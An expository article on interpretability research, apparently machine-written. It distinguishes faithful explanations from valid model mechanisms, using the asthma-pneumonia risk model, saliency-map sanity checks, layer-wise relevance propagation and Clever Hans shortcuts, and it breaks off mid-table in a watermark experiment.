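# Faithful explanations of invalid reasoning: what interpretability shows about a model and what it does not

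## Two questions about an explanation: does it match the model, and is the model right?

Interpretability, or explainability, is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit a body of examples. The people who ran the procedure usually cannot tell from those numbers why the model gives one answer and not another, so researchers have built methods that produce explanations in the form of pictures, diagrams, graphs or text. Doctors, lenders and software developers use these explanations to decide how far to rely on a model and what to fix in it.

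An explanation can misdescribe the model. It can also correctly describe a model that works in the wrong way, for instance one that relies on a coincidence in its training data. A medical case from the 1990s shows that one of these faults can occur without the other.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project that had applied machine learning to pneumonia two decades earlier. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, scoring 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. On this scale, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The team still rejected the networks, because a different system that learned readable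 rules from the same data had produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. But according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the doctors whom the modellers asked about the rule thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma also tend to seek treatment sooner.

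Caruana and colleagues went back to records of 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died, with a type of model that a person can read directly. It computes a patient's risk as a sum:

log-odds of death = b + Σ sⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ sⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here b is a baseline, each sⱼ is a curve that turns one feature of the patient (age, temperature, asthma) into a number of risk points, and each sⱼₖ does the same for a pair of features. One extra point more than doubles the odds of death. The model had 46 single features and ten pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs. Its score of 0.857 was slightly higher than that of every other method in the comparison. Its asthma term was negative, which means the new model had also learned the old rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk.

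There is little doubt that the graphs match the model, since all the model does is add them up. If someone changes the asthma entry in a patient's record and runs the model again, the total changes by the amount on the graph (plus the change in any pair term that includes asthma). But a hospital that followed the model in deciding whom to admit would send home some of the patients who most need hospital care.

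Because the rule sits in a term of its own, an expert can delete it or redraw the graph so that asthma adds to the risk. The 1990s team could have patched the neural network for asthma too, but they worried that it might have learned similar rules that nobody could see. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive care, and the network had learned that pregnancy is protective. In the readable model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues guessed that early and aggressive treatment explained these too. Cancer raised the predicted risk, and there are several good medical reasons why it should. The graphs for asthma and cancer describe the model equally accurately, so it took medical knowledge to recognize that the asthma term was wrong.

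### Right for an insurer, wrong for an admissions desk

Whether the asthma rule is correct depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for actuarial use, because a health insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get, and asthmatics do well under that care. But the model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment.

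An insurer needs the probability that a patient with given features will die under the usual care for such patients, while an admissions desk needs the probability that the same patient will die if they go home. For most patients the two probabilities may be close, but for asthmatics they differ, and the hospital records contain few asthmatics who went home. The rule would therefore have improved the model's score on a test using more records of the same sort. The researchers could not ethically withhold care from asthmatics to collect the missing cases.

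Errors of this kind may not come to light once a model is in use. The asthma error probably would, because patients whom the model had rated safe would die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the error would stay hidden. A cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of useless radiotherapy, so it trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth and treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre now withholds treatment from the people it would have helped, they die sooner, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a whole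 class of prediction models behaves like this. They advise judging a model by its effect on treatment decisions and patients, because a model can predict well after deployment even when the treatment policy based on it is harmful.

### Faithful, plausible, reliable, valid

The pneumonia case involves several different merits of an explanation, which researchers have not always distinguished. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate two of them, faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reports how the model produced its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. A program that learns to imitate human-written justifications will produce plausible text, but that text may have nothing to do with the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that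 a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and they suggest that this may be the worst case.

They also caution that faithfulness comes in degrees, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and that researchers should check a label such as "inherently interpretable" like any other claim. The pneumonia model passes this check because anyone can redo its sum, but the check covers only the sum. "Asthma protects people from pneumonia" is a person's causal interpretation of the graph, and Caruana and colleagues themselves warn against reading it that way.

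Later work has mostly kept this meaning of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, though they find that the tests in use can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists it alongside plausibility and utility, which is whether the explanation helps people reach their goals. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a stricter definition than most, requiring a faithful explanation to identify every factor that mattered causally and describe correctly how the factors worked together. Even under this definition, a complete and correct account of bad reasons would count as faithful.

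Some definitions of faithfulness also require the reasoning to be correct. One of the two definitions in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) counts a model's written reasoning as faithful only if every step agrees with the correct solution. A model that made a mistake and reported it accurately would be unfaithful by that definition, but faithful and wrong in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

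A model is *reliable* if its outputs are right on the cases that people have tested. Its mechanism is *valid* if it relies on information relevant to the task and uses it correctly according to a stated *standard*, which can be a rule, a theory of the phenomenon, a formal specification or a norm. A *shortcut* is a feature or rule that gives right answers on the available data but is invalid by the standard. The asthma rule is a shortcut if the standard is who needs care, but not if the standard is who dies under existing care.

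Let *f* be the phenomenon or task, *h* the model and *g* the explanation, in notation adapted from Oh and Jin (2026), *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*.

- Reliability compares outputs: does *h*(*x*) agree with *f*(*x*) for the tested inputs *x*?
- Faithfulness relates *g* to *h*: does the explanation correctly describe how the model gets from *x* to *h*(*x*)?
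- Validity concerns the route itself: does the way in which *h* gets from *x* to *h*(*x*) meet the standard?

Oh and Jin argue that an explanation of a model, however reliable and faithful, cannot show whether the model works the way the phenomenon it models does.

The form of *g* depends on the method. A *heatmap* is a picture of scores that estimate how much each part of an input, such as a patch of an X-ray or a word in a sentence, contributed to the output. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property from the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A *circuit* is a part of the network that researchers identify as carrying out a given behaviour and describe step by step. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer.

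### Four combinations

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, and the model's mechanism can be valid or invalid, which gives four combinations. The table illustrates them with the factorial of 3, written 3!, which is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) uses the same calculation to illustrate unfaithful explanations, and the bottom row of the table adapts two of its examples.

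| | Valid mechanism | Invalid mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | The model multiplies 1 × 2 × 3, and its written steps report the multiplication. | The model adds 1 + 2 + 3, which also makes 6, and its written steps report the addition. |
| **Unfaithful explanation** | The written steps contain a slip and end in 8, but the model multiplies correctly inside and answers 6. | The user suggests the answer 3; the model copies it and writes "3! = 3" as if it had worked this out. |

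The adding model belongs in the top right cell, a faithful explanation of an invalid mechanism. It gets 1! and 3! right, so a test with only those two questions would make it look perfectly reliable. For 4! it answers 10 instead of 24. A reader who knows what a factorial is would notice the error much sooner by reading the model's written steps. Faithful explanations are useful in practice because an accurate account of a bad method tends to look wrong to someone who knows the subject, as the asthma rule did.

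An odd-looking explanation reveals a flaw in the model only if the explanation is accurate, and it may just be wrong. Showing that a model uses a shortcut takes a separate test, normally an *intervention*, in which someone changes an input, an internal activation or a reasoning step and checks whether the output changes. For the pneumonia model, changing the asthma entry is such a test. The equivalent for a large neural network can take a lot of work.

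Some evidence suggests that faithfulness and accuracy are only loosely related in real language models too. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) asked models two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from, then searched each model's internal activations for the intermediate answer given in its explanation (Ingmar Bergman, say). In Gemma-2-27B, the largest model tested, the intermediate answer was present in 68.8% of cases where the final answer was right and 60.2% of cases where it was wrong. In Gemma-2-2B, the smallest, the order was reversed, with 48.4% for right answers and 57.6% for wrong ones. These are rough measures of faithfulness, because finding a name inside a model doesn't show that the model used it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) planted flawed reasoning in the outputs of twelve open models and checked whether the models'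 reasoning and answers responded coherently. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, it found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between accuracy and faithfulness.

### Where the standard comes from

A model of something in nature is judged against the structure of the phenomenon, which Oh and Jin define as its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. People often know that structure only in part. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether retirement and a change of insurance explained the first jump, and whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out that the model had picked up noise. The graph describes the model exactly at both ages, but nobody could say whether the model was right to include the jumps.

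Logic and arithmetic are easier in this respect because their rules exist in full before anyone trains a model. Adding is the wrong way to compute a factorial, whatever the data look like. Han and colleagues' benchmark includes questions about whether a set of premises supports a conclusion, and the answers to those do not depend on past cases either.

Decisions about people also involve norms. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice listing the "principal reasons", and Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring those reasons to accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. A lender could fully meet this demand for faithfulness and still report a reason that the law forbids or that most people would think unfair. A norm may rule out a feature even if it predicts well. For example, the asthma rule gives the insurer a sound forecast, but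 whether an insurer may set prices by medical history is a question of law and ethics that the hospital's records of who died can't answer.

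## How tests of explanations mix up the two questions

Researchers can't look up the true explanation of a large neural network's output and check a heatmap or a written justification against it, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They may blank out part of the input, scramble the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or plant a false fact in the model, then see whether the results fit the explanation. Another popular test compares the explanation with what a person would have pointed to. This measures something closer to validity than faithfulness, though papers often report it as a sign of a good explanation.

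### Deleting what the heatmap highlights

If a heatmap is right about which pixels mattered, removing the highest-scoring ones should quickly lower the model's confidence. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko built two tests on this idea in *RISE* (2018), a paper on heatmaps for image classifiers. In the *deletion* test, a program overwrites pixels with a constant value, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the probability of the predicted class as it goes. The test score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. The *insertion* test starts from a degraded image and restores pixels in the same order, so a higher test score is better.

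Neither test depends on anyone's opinion about where the model ought to look, but their weakness is that they rely on altered images. A photograph with a grey hole in it may resemble nothing in the training data, so the model's confidence could fall because of the hole itself rather than the loss of what was there. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which introduces a newer heatmap method, treats such scores as imperfect for this reason.

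### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A heatmap that shows what a network has learned should change as the learned weights disappear. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a widely used method, stayed almost the same throughout. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Two other methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed the test. Plain gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, while Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarser map.

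In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled set. These networks could only memorise the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The Guided Backpropagation map of such a network still covered most of a handwritten zero. Anyone judging the map by eye could have concluded that the network had learned the shape of a zero.

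A bad method can also pass the scrambling test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise scores very well, because two noisy images have little in common. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same after scrambling. If the intact early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, scrambling the later layers cannot make the lake affect the output. Guided Backpropagation even beat plain gradients in their version of the deletion test. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, but they advise against ranking or rejecting methods by this test alone.

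### Planting a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to supply the missing answer key by editing language models so that the reason for an answer would be known in advance. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they would edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

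This makes it possible to test the tests. A faithfulness metric F should give the Berlin explanation a higher score than the London explanation when it is applied to the Berlin copy. Its *diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs that it ranks correctly:

D(F) = (1/|Z|) Σ 1[F(faithful explanation) > F(unfaithful explanation)]

Z is the set of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. This test separates faithfulness from correctness more cleanly than most. Both explanations in the example are geographically false, so a metric can't score higher by favouring true statements.

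Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics for written explanations on two models and four tasks. Chance is 0.5, and no metric scored significantly above it on every task with both models. The most dependable metric rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It was significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons, but its highest score was only 0.609. Metrics that give a yes or no often scored close to zero, at least partly because the scoring formula gives no credit for ties. On a fact-checking task, the yes-or-no version of one metric scored 0.008 and the graded version scored 0.824.

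These results depend on the edits having worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava supplied the false facts in the prompt and wrote explanations to match, without checking directly that each model used the planted fact. They checked indirectly by measuring whether the model found the supposedly faithful explanation less surprising than the other one. It nearly always did in the fact-checking task, but in a task using analogies between capital cities it did less than half the time. Low scores on the analogies may therefore reflect failed edits.

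### Why faithfulness tests disagree

Even tests that do compare an explanation with the model can rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues studied this for heatmaps and for *rationales*, which are selected parts of an input, such as a few words from a review. They wrote a faithfulness score in a general form:

Faith(e; x, s) = A over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; s)

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score for the output being explained. Each comparison ω pairs x with an altered input x′. The distribution ν determines which alterations to try, the rule ℓ determines what counts as a good response from the model, and A combines the results, usually by averaging.

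Comprehensiveness, a common test of a rationale R, removes the words in R and measures the fall in the score, s(x) − s(x′). A large fall is good because it means the output depended on those words. Sufficiency removes everything except R, so a small fall is good because it means those words were enough. Infidelity treats the numbers in a heatmap as predictions of how much the score will fall when someone alters the input, and measures the error.

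Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case with four input features and three heatmaps in which these tests disagree completely. For the tests that need a rationale, R is each heatmap's two highest-scoring features.

| Two highest-scoring features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
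| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each heatmap scores best on one test. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to an ambiguity in the explanations: highlighting a set of features can mean that the output depended on them or that they would have been enough by themselves to produce it. Requiring explanations to be accurate does not settle which meaning is intended. They argue that people should choose a test based on how they will use the explanation.

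They fitted eight published tests into the general form and required the rule ℓ to depend on the model's score for x, x′ or both. The tests can rest on different ideas of what an explanation means, but all check it against the model's behaviour. A test that compares a heatmap with a person's drawing cannot meet the requirement on ℓ.

### Pointing at the horse

Such tests are common because many image collections come with boxes or outlines people have drawn around the objects. In the *pointing game*, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside the box. *Intersection over union* is the area shared by the highlighted region and the box, divided by the total area the two cover. For text, researchers can compare the highlighted words with words that people marked as good reasons.

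Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using human judgements or human-supplied answers to test faithfulness, because these reflect what the model should do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score input features, criticises overlap measures for conflating plausibility with faithfulness. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko had already warned in *RISE* that locating the object is only a proxy and may miss what caused the decision, though they also reported pointing-game results.

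An invented example shows how wrong the proxy can be. Suppose a photograph consists of sixteen tiles. A horse fills four, a caption fills another four, and someone has drawn a box around the horse. A classifier labels the picture "horse" with probability 0.9, but it relies entirely on the caption. (A real horse classifier turned out to have much the same fault.) Deleting each caption tile lowers the probability by 0.2, and deleting the horse has no effect.

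One heatmap highlights the four caption tiles, and another highlights the four horse tiles. The deletion score is the average of the probabilities at the start and after each of the first four deletions. For the caption map, that is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.5. For the horse map, it is 0.9, because the probability stays at 0.9 throughout. The table also gives the scores of the same two maps for a second classifier, which relies on the horse in the same way and ignores the caption.

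| | Deletion, classifier relies on caption (lower is better) | Deletion, classifier relies on horse (lower is better) | Overlap with the box (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the caption | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Map of the horse | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the classifier that relies on the caption, deletion ranks the caption map first, but overlap ranks it last. For the other classifier, the deletion scores swap, while the overlap scores stay the same because they depend only on the map and the box. Overlap therefore identifies the faithful map only if the classifier uses the horse, and whether it does is often what people wanted to learn from the heatmap. A laboratory that chose its heatmap method by overlap could choose one that hides shortcuts.

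Overlap is more useful once a test such as deletion has supported the map's faithfulness. Low overlap then suggests that the model relies on something outside the box, which makes overlap a rough test of validity. It is rough because it uses the box as the standard, and some of the surroundings may be good evidence. *SVD-Fusion CAM* describes maps that score poorly on location because the classifier relies on context.

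Tests of whether explanations help people have a similar weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting the model's errors, even though the highlighting would not reflect how the model reached its answers.

### Better-placed heatmaps on brain scans

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found that overlap and faithfulness diverged in a medical classifier. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. Some networks had ordinary training, and others had an added term that encourages consistent heatmaps, so that flipping a scan, for example, should flip its heatmap. The training did not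 use the tumour outlines that radiologists had drawn.

With the extra term, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans, up from 27.2%. The share of the heatmap's brightness inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. The tests that alter the scans gave mixed results. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 with and without the term. Someone looking only at the first two measures might well report that the explanations had improved.

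The study covers one dataset and one type of network, and the deletion scores varied by about 0.07 between patient groups, so the small differences mean little. The two sets of networks are also hard to compare because each was scored on its own heatmaps. A deletion score can change because the heatmap got worse or because the network reacts differently to missing pixels. Akter and colleagues conclude only that the gain in overlap did not come with a consistent gain in faithfulness.

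For pituitary tumours, accuracy was above 94% with either kind of training, yet the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans. Earlier researchers showed that cues outside the tumour, including the anatomy visible in the chosen slice, are enough to predict tumour type in this dataset. The heatmaps may therefore be inaccurate, or they may accurately show that the model relied on a shortcut. Overlap scores cannot distinguish these possibilities, and Akter and colleagues do not claim to know which is right.

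Heatmaps can also help change what a model relies on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes training methods that penalise a model for responding to parts of the input that people have marked as irrelevant. If the penalty makes the model rely less on a known confounder, that is some evidence that the scores were tracking the model's behaviour, but faithfulness still needs a separate test.

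### Soundness in a definition of faithfulness

The same mixture can occur in a definition. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues list four properties that they want from a chain of thought if it is to serve as a faithful explanation:

- *Causal relevance*: the steps matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would affect the answer.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer comes from the stated reasons, and not from something unstated such as a hint in the prompt.
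- *Completeness*: the text leaves out no critical cause.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards of correctness, such as logic or the law.

The first three properties concern whether the text matches the model, while soundness concerns whether the reasoning is good. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but in the next paragraph they call the four properties "jointly necessary".

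The two statements imply opposite conclusions about the model that works out 3! by adding 1 + 2 + 3 and says so. Its written steps are relevant, its answer depends on them and nothing is missing, so its report is unfaithful only if a faithful report must also be sound.

Barez and colleagues want a chain of thought to be sound because they sometimes hope for models that reason well in terms people can follow, so that the decision process gives people useful signals. But if a model's reasoning is sound, an accurate account of it will be sound too. Requiring soundness as well as accuracy therefore makes a difference only when the model reasons badly, and then it rules out the accurate account.

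The paper describes three ways in which chains of thought go wrong, and all three would still count as unfaithful if its definition did not require soundness, because each breaks at least one of the other requirements. In one example, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. The 16 is a mathematical error, but the text is unfaithful because it does not show how the model got to 13.

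### A survey of 1,000 papers

Barez and colleagues also estimated how often researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations. They collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, from April 2024 to June 2025, that mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. A program extracted the main sections and any sentences about interpretability, explainability or transparency, and OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the papers into five levels. Papers that used none of these terms were automatically assigned to the lowest level.

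At the lowest level, a paper does not claim that chains of thought make a model interpretable. At the second level, a paper uses the idea only as rhetoric. At the third, it presents the chain of thought to readers as an explanation, but no method or argument depends on that text. At the fourth, a method depends on the text, for instance because researchers read it to diagnose errors. At the fifth, a safety or deployment argument depends on it. GPT-4o's instructions included a question to separate the two highest levels from the rest: if someone proved that chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation, which of the paper's claims would become false?

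GPT-4o put 18.6% of the papers at the fourth level and 3.1% at the top level, which together make up the headline figure of 21.7%. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37).

The headline figure may be too high. Barez and colleagues classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two classifications were within one level of each other for 80% of the papers, but GPT-4o placed ten papers in the top two levels that the human annotator placed lower. Ten is a lot for a sample expected to contain about 22 papers at those levels, although GPT-4o may have missed others. Nine of the ten used chains of thought in their methods, for example as a training signal, but made no explicit claim about interpretability.

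Even a perfect count would measure how many papers depend on chains of thought being faithful, not how many confuse faithfulness with validity. Suppose one team reads a model's reasoning to find its mistakes, while another calls a medical system safe because its reasoning is visible. Both papers would count towards the 21.7%, but only the second team has assumed that visible reasoning is trustworthy.

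## Heatmaps that pointed to the wrong part of the image

In 2016, researchers reported using a heatmap to discover that an image classifier recognised some horses by a line of text in the corner of the photograph. They returned to the finding in a broader study in 2019, and it became a standard example of what heatmaps can do. In 2026, another group argued that heatmaps tend to highlight such text whether or not the classifier relies on it. Judging between the two groups requires some knowledge of how the heatmap method works.

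### Passing the score back

The method is *layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP. An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "horse", by passing numbers from the pixels through several layers of simple units called neurons. LRP starts from the finished score and shares it out in the opposite direction, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a portion. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, require the portions to add up to the score:

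Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

Here f(x) is the score for image x, and Rₚ is the share of it, or *relevance*, that goes to pixel p. At each step, a neuron j with relevance Rⱼ passes it down to the neurons i in the layer below:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

The number zᵢⱼ is how much neuron i contributed to neuron j, usually the activation of i multiplied by the weight of the connection. If i supplied half of j's input, i gets half of j's relevance.

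Suppose an image has only two pixels. One is from a horse and has the value 1, and the other is from a text tag and has the value 2. Neuron A multiplies them by 2 and 1, so each contributes 2 and A's activation is 4. Neuron B multiplies them by 0 and 3, so its activation is 6 and comes entirely from the tag. The output adds A to half of B, which makes 4 + 3 = 7. The backward pass therefore assigns a relevance of 4 to A and 3 to B.

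| | Horse pixel | Tag pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution to B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Relevance from A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Relevance from B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Final relevance | 2 | 5 | 7 |

In this network, setting the tag pixel to 0 lowers the output by 5, and setting the horse pixel to 0 lowers it by 2. These interventions match the pixels' relevance scores. The sum rule alone does not guarantee this match, since a heatmap that gave all 7 points to the horse would also obey it. In a real network, many neurons switch off when their input falls below a threshold, so setting a pixel to 0 can change the output by more or less than its relevance. Relevance can also be negative, when a pixel is evidence against the class.

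### The horse and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image. The other was a neural network pretrained on other images. Both did very well on the test photographs, including those of horses.

LRP highlighted the horse and its rider for the network, but for the Fisher-vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where a tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. Nobody had noticed, because people do not usually look through thousands of training images. The test photographs came from the same collection, so relying on the tag gave right answers there too.

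The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs. The Fisher-vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the network's stayed almost the same. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These two tests show, independently of the heatmaps, that the classifier used the tag.

Researchers call such cases *Clever Hans* effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Whether a strategy counts as one can depend on the standard used to judge it. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a computer version of pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, and its games showed that it scored by nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. This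 works well in the computer game, but a real pinball machine would probably register a tilt and end the player's turn.

### Sorting heatmaps by the thousand

The tag was missing from four fifths of the horse pictures, so someone who looked at a handful of heatmaps could easily have missed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps for a whole class into groups:

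1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link heatmaps that resemble each other, and use the pattern of links to divide them into clusters.
4. Check how clearly the clusters separate. The pattern of links has a series of characteristic numbers, its eigenvalues, and a large jump between one and the next suggests distinct groups.

A person then looks at a few clusters instead of thousands of pictures and decides whether each one makes sense. The Fisher-vector classifier's horse pictures fell into four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another it lay on wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding event. In the other two it lay on the source tag, with upright photographs in one and wide ones in the other. The classifier thus recognised some horses in a reasonable way and others by a shortcut, which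 a single verdict on how it recognises horses would have missed.

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network whose horse heatmaps had looked sensible. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers' software added strips called padding to the edges of other pictures. In photographs of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and one cluster of aeroplane heatmaps showed relevance in this padding. The researchers had inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. When they changed how the software filled the edges, the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed that the padding mattered.

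### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers are now built on a larger model trained on images without class labels. A fault in such a model can spread to every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) searched these models for shortcuts. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

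Kauffmann and colleagues' medical case uses PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions. It converts an X-ray into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to images that it treats as similar. The researchers trained a simple classifier on these lists to detect COVID-19. Most of the X-rays without COVID-19 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had collected them before the pandemic. All the X-rays with COVID-19, and some without it, came from a mixed collection on GitHub.

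The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image in the test set correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negatives (40%). The exact rate is uncertain with so few images, but the classifier did much worse on them than on the NIH images. A hospital would get X-rays of patients with and without the disease from the same machines, so the GitHub figures are probably the better guide to how the classifier would do in practice.

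To find the cause, the researchers used an extension of LRP called BiLRP, which explains why a model treats two images as similar. If Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the list for image x, the similarity of x and x′ is

Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

BiLRP traces each Φₖ back to the pixels of both images and multiplies the resulting scores, which gives a score for every pair of patches, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the highest scores linked pieces of text printed on the two images, and the lungs contributed little. Heatmaps of the finished classifier also highlighted annotations, which in negative images were typically in the upper right corner, as in the NIH data. Kauffmann and colleagues concluded that the GitHub negatives lacked the kind of annotation that the classifier associated with healthy patients.

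This fits the error rates well, but the researchers did not erase the text from the X-rays and rerun the classifier. The text is therefore a likely but unproven cause, and other differences between the two collections could have contributed.

They did run such a test on photographs of trucks. Heatmaps suggested that CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP derives, used a logo in the corner to recognise garbage trucks. When they pasted a similar logo onto every test picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55.1% of its errors were other vehicles labelled as garbage trucks. For three other models, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The logo was a shortcut for CLIP in particular, even though all four models classified the same pictures.

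A factory-inspection model had a less visible fault. It flagged a product as defective if its photograph differed enough from pictures of sound products. The heatmaps mostly covered the actual defects, but a version of the heatmaps that also separated coarse from fine detail showed that some of the model's score came from fine-grained noise in the background. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such noise, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

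### Watermarks that light up anyway

In the horse and truck cases, the heatmap highlighted something that interventions later showed to be important. But a heatmap method that highlighted every tag, whether or not the model used it, would also have done well in those cases. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this possibility in *Feature salience* (February 2026).

The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and prepared three versions of the collection. In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the animal. In the *balanced* version, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it didn't help. The third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained neural networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table shows their scores on a scale where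 50 means guessing and 100 means a perfect ranking of dogs above cats.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
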